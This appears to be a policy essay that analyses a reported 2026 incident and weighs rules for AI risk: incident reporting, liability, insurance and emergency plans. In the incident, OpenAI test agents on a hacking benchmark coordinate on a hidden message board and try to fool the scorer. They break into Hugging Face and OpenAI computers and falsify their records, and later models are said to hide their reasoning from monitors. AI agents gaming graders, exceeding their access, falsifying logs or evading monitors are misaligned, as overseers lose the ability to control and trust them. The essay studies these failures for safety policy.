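The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each agent, a copy of a model that can run commands as well as write, had to use a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. There were 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, without internet access.

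Agents stuck on impossible tasks found a way to leave messages for one another on a service inside OpenAI. About 1,200 agents used this message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the findings separately, writes that the agents needed only four hours to develop a way to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed the automated scorer would also check how they got the flag, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks.

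The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. On 10 July an agent found login credentials for the platform exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon agents were running commands on the company's servers, and about 700 took part. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and only secondarily to steal answers. They gained nothing by it, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had found the flag.

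Agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, or unethical, and joined anyway. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90 percent of them quickly took part. Some refused, including one that called the break-in "clearly unethical."

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July. Over the next six days, the agents attacked OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full control of a cluster of its research computers. An alert that day led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests. OpenAI says the agents did not affect its products or customer data. Most of the activity came from a single research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

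### Who responded, and how they noticed

Everyone who needed to respond was able to. Hugging Face closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the intrusion to the police. Its staff needed AI to keep up with the attackers, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They first tried commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff then ran an open model on their own computers and analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A company without the skill or hardware to do that would have fallen behind the attackers.

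OpenAI had its first warnings in late May, nearly eight weeks before the alert on 19 July, when a team there saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, heavy use by agents crashed the service they used for messages. Security staff rebuilt the service, which also wiped the board, but the leaders of that response did not know the board existed. As after Davis-Besse, the warning had not reached the people who could have acted on it. Testing resumed, and the agents had a new board by 8 July.

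Tracing the attack also took luck. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose they were. It suspected that an attacker was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one. OpenAI did not know that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, while investigating the alert on its own network, and admitted responsibility the next day. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, that alert might never have gone off, and the public might still blame a human hacker.

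### How far investigators explained it

Investigators know a great deal about what the agents did but are less sure why, and the explanation changed in the first five weeks. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and broke in to get the answers. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents already had a way to produce the answers and were trying to deceive the scorer. A company that accepted OpenAI's first account might respond only by hiding its answer keys better, which would not stop agents that try to tamper with their grades.

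The evidence was not entirely reliable. Some agents learned to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7 percent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the investigators received contained a falsified step. The falsifications they found were small, obvious tests, and Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. But the investigators could not rule out having missed larger ones. They also had far too much to read in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. One of the models they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken a small part in the attack.

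OpenAI traces the causes to training. Its staff identified four habits that contributed: cheating to earn rewards, refusing to give up on impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and taking on other agents' goals. Unauthorized messages and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that helped produce the main model, and training had reinforced the probing.

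OpenAI had also run the tests without the protections of its public products. In a later experiment, giving a model ChatGPT's normal instructions and setup could make it more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding computers. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not turned them on for these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

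All of this is plausible, but nobody outside the company has checked it. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators excluded how the behavior arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, and what happened on OpenAI's computers after 13 July. It also excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which matters most for using the attack to predict a larger failure.

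Nobody could put the question to the main model either, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the attack and said that even its own researchers could not use it. This was a sensible precaution with a dangerous model, but it also prevented anyone from rerunning the failure.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their independence was limited. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove any information that was not already public, and they kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They stand by their conclusions and say they noted anything important that OpenAI removed.

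A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the agency that investigates American plane crashes, and thought the law should require this after serious incidents if companies would not agree to it. METR's request is milder. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

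### What governments did

Several official actions followed the attack, but following it is not the same as resulting from it.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Link to the attack | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | White House accord with six AI companies | Covers similar behavior; cause unproved | Voluntary |
| October | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demands on Anthropic and OpenAI | Concern safety incidents in general | Companies must answer; no new rule |
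| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Direct | Binding if the court agrees |
| 3 December | Deadlines for the accord | Same as for the accord | Voluntary |
| Possibly December | European Commission investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI | Follow reports of agents hacking other systems | Binding law that predates the attack |

The accord came 70 days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead,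 project optimism and police yourselves."

On 3 December the six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed that by 31 December each would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and by then each company will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

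One purpose of the controls is to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This fairly describes what happened in July, so the attack probably influenced the accord. But the article, a Reuters report, does not mention the attack, and Anthropic had reported similar escapes of its own.

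The link is clearest in California. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating OpenAI after the attack, which he now calls "entirely foreseeable". He is suing the company for unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance, and wants the court to make it change how it works and give up any profits from the risky practices. He is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026).

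In the complaint, Bonta's office also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details and answered subpoenas mostly with material that was already public. According to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replied that it had published detailed reports and cooperated, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. The court has not ruled on any of this. Some lawsuits against OpenAI were not prompted by the attack. Florida sued in June, before it happened, and at least eight states have brought cases over harm to ChatGPT's users.

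CBS News (2026) reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the FTC, which enforces American consumer protection law, has subpoenaed both companies. Its investigation began the same summer as the attack, but that does not establish that the attack caused it. The FTC's chairman also helps lead the White House's AI task force, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Trump unveils AI task force*. He therefore helps oversee companies' voluntary commitments while heading an agency that can compel them to answer questions.

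Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps within the month. The Commission's power to fine them under the AI Act began on 2 August, three weeks after the attack. Legislators had set that date in 2024, so the timing was a coincidence. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers tests like the one in July, which would mean that the binding law Europe already had does not apply to this failure.

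None of the actions in the table had created a new legal duty by early December, more than four months after OpenAI's admission. Congress acted sooner after the Titanic sank, though that disaster killed well over 1,000 people. The attack also fit poorly with the conditions Chatham House identified, since other governments could treat it as one company's failure. A June 2026 order restricting Anthropic's models was compulsory, but it came before the attack.

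### The case for optimism

An optimist can point out that the sequence worked faster here than in most of the historical cases. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion within days, OpenAI admitted responsibility eight days later, and the public had two long reports within seven weeks. The fault appeared in a test of a model that no customer was using. Hugging Face's detection system is also the kind of outside defense that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on. It worked against agents that had defeated OpenAI's controls, though only after they had taken some private data and many passwords.

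OpenAI's changes came sooner than the government's and better matched the causes of the attack. The company paused part of its training, and at the end of August its largest planned run was still on hold. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or in tests. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to halt the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also teaching models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents. A voluntary accord could do some good if the White House's auditors check that these measures work.

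This reading depends on OpenAI continuing to do what it has promised. At Babcock & Wilcox, engineers who understood the problem were not enough.

### The case against

Critics can reply that the companies kept building stronger models before anyone knew whether the repairs worked. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. These models are far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies have found them hard or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives no longer understood how serious the risks are.

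An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. It said it might slow down or hold back even if that required sacrifices, and that it had already delayed one model's training to improve security. Both companies conceded that the danger begins before release, but neither committed to a point at which it would stop.

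Mills's sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones. OpenAI's main repair relies on new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but the sources say that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for the monitors. If so, the repair would have caught July's agents but might miss later ones. According to Boone, California also says in its lawsuit that in early October OpenAI reported finding that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and turn off monitoring.

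Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, was more pessimistic. She had expected to find a few agents stealing answers, and was surprised by how many there were, how well they cooperated, and how hard they tried to alter their records. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier to an AI takeover. She thinks the most advanced agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company within six months.

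The 50 percent figure is an informed judgment, since no scale exists for measuring the distance to a takeover. Her argument about warnings is easier to assess. The agents in the July attack made little effort to hide from people because they were concentrating on the scorer, and agents that tried to could conceal their activity better. She therefore doubts that another warning this clear will come in time. Her forecast period ends around the end of February 2027, but an operation could exist by then without anyone knowing.

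### Whether the agents "went rogue"

People broadly agree on what happened in July but not on what kind of failure it was. Much of it was familiar to security specialists. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the lasting lessons are old ones: isolating anything that runs code, and watching the passwords and accounts that machines use. On this view, the attacker used known methods with new speed and independence. A reader of Cotra's essay asked why OpenAI had not simply run the tests on computers disconnected from everything else.

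Another reader doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description. Perhaps the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks, and sending messages, hiding information and influencing the scorer were useful ways to do it.

The evidence partly supports this. About 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from the 198 that no model had solved, so most of the trouble began with agents that had no honest way to succeed. But devotion to a task does not explain why some agents sacrificed their own results to help others, or why many worked for the group when it did not help their own task. The agents also did not need to hate or resist anyone to be dangerous. Whether or not "rogue" is the best word for this behavior, they took over computers without permission.

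Each description leads to a different remedy. If the attack was an ordinary security failure, companies need better isolation. If the agents' aims were the problem, companies need to change how they train models, and isolation is only a temporary fix. Bonta blames the company's decisions, which suggests penalties and court orders. These remedies are compatible, and OpenAI has adopted versions of the first two. The danger is that people will choose the easiest one and assume the problem is solved.

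### What one attack can show

The attack confirms the weakest of the three premises about AI failures, that some serious ones will be recoverable. It also gives limited support to the premise most optimists need, that recoverable failures will come before unrecoverable ones, because the first serious failure of this kind was recoverable. It cannot show that the same will be true of other dangers, or that people will use the warning well.

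A simple calculation shows how much the July attack should change an observer's estimate of the share of recoverable AI failures that lead to rules that work. Suppose she starts by treating every possible share as equally likely, which makes her estimate 50 percent. If the attack eventually produces such a rule, her estimate should rise to 67 percent, and if it does not, it should fall to 33 percent. In the earlier model, where recoverable failures are ten times as common as unrecoverable ones, the chance that catastrophe comes before a working rule is about 13 percent under the higher estimate and 23 percent under the lower one. In December 2026 she cannot yet tell which estimate to use, because the auditors have not started and the court has not ruled.

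She should also count the failures that drew less attention. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. The July attack became public after an outside company noticed intruders on its servers and said so. When agents break the rules inside their developer's network, there may be no outside victim to report it.

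## Learning and making rules before a disaster

Airlines, like AI companies, can have failures that only insiders know about. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

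### Near misses and tests

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a safety reporting system in 1975. Pilots did not want to confess to an agency that could punish them, so NASA has collected the reports since 1976. Its analysts remove the names, look for patterns and send out warnings. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally imposes no penalty, unless the case involves a crime or an accident. NASA has received more than two million reports, largely because reporting a mistake can protect people from a penalty.

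Data on near misses, however plentiful, is useful only if someone acts on it. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then examined data the FAA already had before the collision and counted 15,214 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner had come within about a nautical mile of each other near that airport, with less than 400 feet between their altitudes.

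The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, goes further and calculates how close each near miss came to disaster. It began its Accident Sequence Precursor program in 1979, on advice it had received in 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island. Its analysts start with a real event, such as a failed pump, and use a model of the plant to estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and the core would have been damaged. They count the event as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million, and as a significant one if it was at least one in 1,000. For the cavity that workers found at Davis-Besse in 2002, they estimated the chance at about six in 1,000.

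This lets a regulator estimate how often a disaster will happen without waiting for one. Suppose an event leaves only two backups to prevent a disaster, and each independently has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. The chance of disaster is then 1 in 10,000, and 20 such events a year would lead to a disaster about once in 500 years. But if the backups share a flaw, so that when one fails the other also fails half the time, the chance is 1 in 200 and a disaster would happen about once in ten years. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how well the analysts know how the safeguards depend on one another. That would be a serious problem with AI, because a company may use one model to monitor another that it trained in much the same way.

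No one has a comparable model for AI. Investigators of the July 2026 attack could describe what the agents did but could not calculate how likely the attack had been to end in catastrophe.

AI incident reporting is also less developed. According to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, 36 experts who met in London in December 2025 concluded that current methods detect incidents too late and that definitions of an incident are inconsistent. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident by actual harm, such as a death. California's law on advanced models, SB 53, covers some near misses. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Future Society points out that neither law settles whether a report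 should automatically have consequences for the company.

The meeting's recommendations included compulsory reporting of severe incidents and voluntary reporting of near misses. Voluntary reporting works in aviation because NASA's scheme protects the person who reports. An AI company that admits a near miss may get bad publicity and a lawsuit. California's complaint against OpenAI, for example, uses the company's own admissions against it. A similar scheme for AI would have to offer companies or their employees some protection, which would make it harder to punish them for what they reported.

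Companies can also look for failures deliberately before they release a model. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised to give government evaluators early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting a common scale for how severe a jailbreak is. The draft scores four things:

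- how much the jailbreak lets an attacker do that existing tools do not
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone could find it

This resembles the NRC's ranking of precursors, but it relies on judgment instead of calculated probabilities. The commitments are also voluntary. Testing before release can itself cause a failure, and no scale can remove that risk. This happened when the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

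### Liability for harm that nobody could pay for

The prospect of a lawsuit can make a company careful before it harms anyone. If it expects to pay for all the damage it causes, it has reason to spend up to the expected cost of that damage on prevention. But the threat weakens when the damage is more than the company could pay. Suppose that releasing an AI system carries a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion. A company worth $20 billion can lose at most $20 billion, so its expected loss is only $40 million, one fiftieth of the expected harm. If the catastrophe would also destroy the courts, the company would expect to pay no damages.

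In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes charging companies for the risk of a catastrophe when a related but smaller failure occurs. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 in harm, and the company owes them $10 million in ordinary damages. If the court also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, it would add the expected harm of $2 billion as punitive damages, or $20 million for each participant.

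Weil acknowledges that estimating that chance would be very hard. But he argues that every policy to reduce AI risk depends on some such estimate, and that a jury would at least have seen the system fail, while a regulator has to judge beforehand. He would also make companies strictly liable, even if nobody can show that they were careless. Carelessness is hard to prove when experts don't know how to make advanced systems safe.

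American courts would find the proposal difficult to adopt. They normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to let them far exceed ordinary damages. In the example, they would be 200 times as large. In his summary for the forum LessWrong, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil adds that no court has based such an award on harm that did not happen. He therefore thinks legislation is the more likely route. With legislation, companies would also know the rule before the first case, when it could still affect their decisions.

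The larger problem is that the proposal needs small failures to come first. If only one in ten releases as risky as the clinical trial system led to a lawsuit, each award would have to be $20 billion for companies to bear the full expected cost. At one in 100, each award would have to be $200 billion, which few companies could pay, and the original problem would return. Weil concedes that liability works poorly if developers expect few warning shots, though he sees no strong reason to think warning shots are unlikely.

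The threat of large awards could even make warnings rarer. Weil acknowledges that companies might eliminate the small failures that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the catastrophic risk behind them. For example, a developer could train a system to avoid minor deceptions that customers notice without removing its tendency to deceive. He proposes allowing the extra damages only where the most cost-effective way to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. To apply this test, a court would have to understand what caused the failure, which investigators often cannot establish for AI.

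The attack on Hugging Face resembles the cases Weil has in mind, because it did limited damage but pointed to a greater danger. But California is seeking penalties based on how often OpenAI broke the law, not on how much worse the attack could have been.

### Insurance

Congress dealt with the same problem in nuclear power in 1957, before the first large commercial reactor in the United States was running. A government study that year estimated that a very bad accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. The Price-Anderson Act required operators to buy that insurance, added a government guarantee of $500 million and capped total liability at $560 million, or 8 percent of the study's estimate of property damage. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a fund that every reactor operator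 must pay into after a major accident.

The Price-Anderson Act was passed before a disaster, but more to compensate victims and make the nuclear industry possible than to make operators careful. No American accident has led to claims that reached its cap on liability; insurers paid about $71 million after Three Mile Island. Weil rejects the act as a model for AI because it relieves companies of responsibility for the worst outcomes. He thinks it was at least defensible for reactors, since regulators knew how to make them safe. But he thinks no rule short of a worldwide ban on building arbitrarily capable AI systems would guarantee their safety.

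Insurance can also increase risk, because a company has less reason to be careful when someone else will pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers reduce harm overall only when their efforts to prevent losses outweigh that effect. They can inspect a company, refuse to cover it, charge more for dangerous practices or pay for safety research. Trout finds that insurers are most likely to reduce harm from rare catastrophes that hurt people other than the company's customers, because nobody pressures a company over a disaster that has never happened the way customers do over a bad product.

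Trout argues that requiring each AI company to carry about $100 million of broad insurance, covering many small harms, would achieve little. Insurers would exclude catastrophes where they could and wait to see claims before working out what to charge. The largest AI companies would insure themselves through subsidiaries, which would have no reason to restrain them.

The better version would apply only to the few companies at the frontier of AI and only to specified catastrophes, and would require at least $2 billion in coverage. Companies could not insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to offer that much, so the government would encourage AI companies to set up a jointly owned insurer, as nuclear operators did, and threaten to make the insurance industry create one if the AI companies refused. Each company would then lose money when another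 had an accident, and the insurer would have to act before an accident happened.

Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the paper. The main objection comes from research on cyber insurance, where insurers have struggled to tell safe companies from dangerous ones. Trout replies that an insurer can require specific precautions without calculating their exact value, and that even a crude premium based on a company's size would discourage the company from expanding too fast.

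The amount of coverage available is the greater limit. According to Trout, no company's combined policies appear to cover more than about $20 billion, which is 2 percent of the cost of the catastrophe in Weil's example. Some AI companies have become much richer since the paper appeared. It put Anthropic's value at about $60 billion, but investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Bove (2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). However, a company's value would fall quickly after a catastrophe, and no policy can pay out after human extinction. Trout hopes that precautions against insurable catastrophes would also reduce existential risk. That depends on the two kinds of disaster having similar causes, as does the value of a warning shot.

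### Plans that are ready before a crisis

Public attention to a disaster may not last long enough for governments to negotiate a response from scratch. Chatham House therefore recommends that governments draft "off-the-shelf" agreements in advance. They would settle the main obligations and how to enforce them early, write the agreement in parts they could match to the crisis, and give the work to existing bodies. They could agree on a draft without committing to adopt it, which makes it easier to start.

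Chatham House gives the example of the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which governments agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a group of chemicals used in refrigeration. The United States had led work on a complete draft years earlier, and it was ready when other governments were willing to agree. But persuading them took years of negotiation, and there was no sudden crisis. The example is good evidence that having a draft saves time, but not that governments will use one in an emergency.

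A draft also has to be acceptable to the governments that must sign it. In 1946, when the atomic bomb had already been used and its danger was obvious to everyone, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of those works concludes that rivals will not see an agreement as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. An AI treaty that let only today's leading companies build advanced models would have the same problem.

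National plans need less agreement. Chatham House proposes emergency powers that take effect automatically when specified conditions occur. Officials could then demand data from companies and temporarily restrict what an AI system does, subject to court review. Developers would build in "kill switches" to shut systems down. Automatic triggers avoid an argument about whether to act, but someone must still notice that the conditions have occurred, which OpenAI was slow to do in July. A kill switch helps only if the system has not copied itself elsewhere or disabled the switch.

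Companies' own safety policies give little guidance on what to do after a failure. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds that they concentrate on prevention, through tests and limits on release, and have no clear plan for cases such as a model that copies itself out of a company but fails to improve itself further. Even very good prevention eventually fails if it is needed often enough. A safeguard that works 99 percent of the time has about a 63 percent chance of failing at least once in 100 independent uses.

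Mengesha proposes a public registry of emergency response plans. An independent panel would choose a set of emergencies, and AI companies, cloud providers, power companies and government agencies would each file a plan covering what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority running the registry would look for gaps in the plans and conflicts between them. To discourage empty promises, participants might post a bond that they would lose if they did not follow their plans. In July, Hugging Face might have learned from such plans which companies to call to ask whose agents were attacking it.

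Nuclear and public health authorities learned to coordinate over decades of practice, but Mengesha argues that people may not be able to learn this way from AI failures, which could become too severe and leave too little time to respond. Drills could supply some of the missing experience. The registry would still depend on people being able to respond, and Mengesha accepts that preventing existential catastrophes remains more valuable than preparing for them.

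### Three rules made without a disaster

Governments and scientists have sometimes restricted a technology before it did much harm. Three often-cited examples are the Asilomar guidelines on gene splicing in 1975, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer in 1987 and the ban on blinding laser weapons in 1995.

The limits that biologists placed on genetic experiments in the 1970s show that people can make rules without a disaster. The biochemist Paul Berg had planned to put genes from a monkey tumor virus into bacteria of a kind that lives in the human gut, but he held back after other scientists objected. In 1974 he and ten colleagues publicly asked researchers to postpone some experiments. Nobody had fallen ill when about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on precautions, with stricter ones for experiments they judged more dangerous. The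 NIH issued its rules the next year and made them a condition of its funding. Later tests were reassuring, so nobody can say that the guidelines prevented a disaster.

The Montreal Protocol is only partly a case of making rules before a disaster. In 1974 two chemists argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that called for research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999.

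Governments signed the Montreal Protocol while research flights to establish the cause of the Antarctic ozone loss were still under way, and before large numbers of people had developed skin cancer from it. But they agreed to binding cuts only after scientists had measured serious damage. The Vienna Convention, signed before the ozone hole was discovered, had no binding cuts. The hole was much like a warning shot, and an unusually clear one because instruments could track it.

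The ban on laser weapons designed to blind people permanently is another real case, though a narrow one. Governments agreed to it in October 1995, before any army had used such weapons widely. Laser accidents had already shown how a beam could injure an eye, and a Chinese manufacturer was advertising a weapon of this kind. Armies could still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, so they gave up little.

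These cases show that regulation does not always need a disaster. They also suggest that it can come first when experts can explain or demonstrate how the harm would happen, and when the people who must accept the limits can do so without giving up much. In 1975 few laboratories were splicing genes, and most of the American ones depended on public money. Chemical companies expected to sell substitutes for CFCs. The 2026 American ban on funding for mirror organisms also fits, since few people had anything to lose. People would lose far more from restrictions on the most capable AI models, because the models are useful for almost everything and the companies that build them are competing for an enormous market.

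### The June 2026 order

The United States briefly restricted two such models without a disaster. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and gave a few trusted organizations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

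The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order gave no details of the danger, and that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model with hundreds of millions of users. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and the government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders judge how serious it was.

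Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the order. *Trump Administration Lifts Export Bans on Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5* reported that the Commerce Department reserved the right to restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments.

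The order shows that a government can act within days on evidence from a test, with no victims. This makes it a better example of learning from a near miss than anything before the Titanic or Bhopal disasters. It also led Anthropic to promise earlier government testing. But officials could move so fast because they used existing powers over exports. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this an escalation in the use of those powers. The order set no standard for how serious a jailbreak must be, so other companies could not learn from it what to avoid.

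The order also addressed only one kind of danger, misuse of a model by its users. A rule about who may use a released model would not have applied to July's attack on Hugging Face, which came from inside a test.

### The costs of precaution

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued against such measures in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written shortly before the June order. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process, all of which the order did.

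The most direct drawback of regulating before a disaster is lost liberty. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, because it feared that criminals would communicate in secret. Courts and officials eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that limits on AI would similarly deprive the public of useful tools to stop a small number of criminals.

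They also think such control is brittle. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. AI has no equally effective physical bottleneck, and freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so a single advance that made training cheaper could defeat the policy. What happened under the June order is some evidence for this view. While Anthropic's models were off, a security company's marketing chief pointed to a freely available Chinese model that reportedly matched Mythos at finding vulnerabilities.

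Kapoor and Narayanan's third objection is that the restrictions would keep growing. To keep anyone from gaining access to dangerous abilities, a government would first have to license new models, then restrict open ones, and perhaps later limit where researchers can work. They ask supporters to say where the restrictions should stop.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience. Computer worms and viruses once let 15-year-olds bring down major websites, and people responded by improving software and paying researchers to find flaws, without restricting access to computers. Against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI. They admit that American governments have been bad at this, because it requires many agencies to cooperate and legislators to fund it. This difficulty is one reason a single presidential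 order looks attractive.

The main reply is that resilience requires a society that can still recover. Every computer attack in their examples left defenders who could repair the damage and improve their software. Their argument is strong for misuse, the subject of their essay, where attackers and defenders can use the same tools. It is weaker for an AI system that could disable the people who would have to respond. Wiener's case for precaution applies to that kind of danger, because nobody could learn from the first disaster.

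The objection about brittleness also depends on the danger. Controlling a few companies achieves little against a criminal with a model that anyone can download. It could do more to stop the most capable system in the world from escaping its developer, because only a few companies can build such a system at first. A rule that binds them could work until others catch up, which might take only months. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that a short delay can give defenders time to prepare, but it helps much less if nobody uses that time. They warn that governments would have to control more and more developers to extend the delay.

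However, precautionary restrictions do not have to escalate. The NIH relaxed its rules on gene splicing as evidence came in, and the June order lasted 18 days. Whether restrictions loosen depends largely on whether officials have to justify keeping them.

### What both sides accept

Both sides of this dispute support some of the same measures. Kapoor and Narayanan name three:

- requirements for AI companies to be open about their systems
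- independent audits
- "safe harbors", meaning legal protection for researchers who test AI systems for safety

Kapoor and Narayanan and the AI Futures Project, which fears an AI takeover, both support incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Government testing before release is close to common ground. Kapoor and Narayanan put voluntary testing near the mild end of their scale and think it could help defenders prepare.

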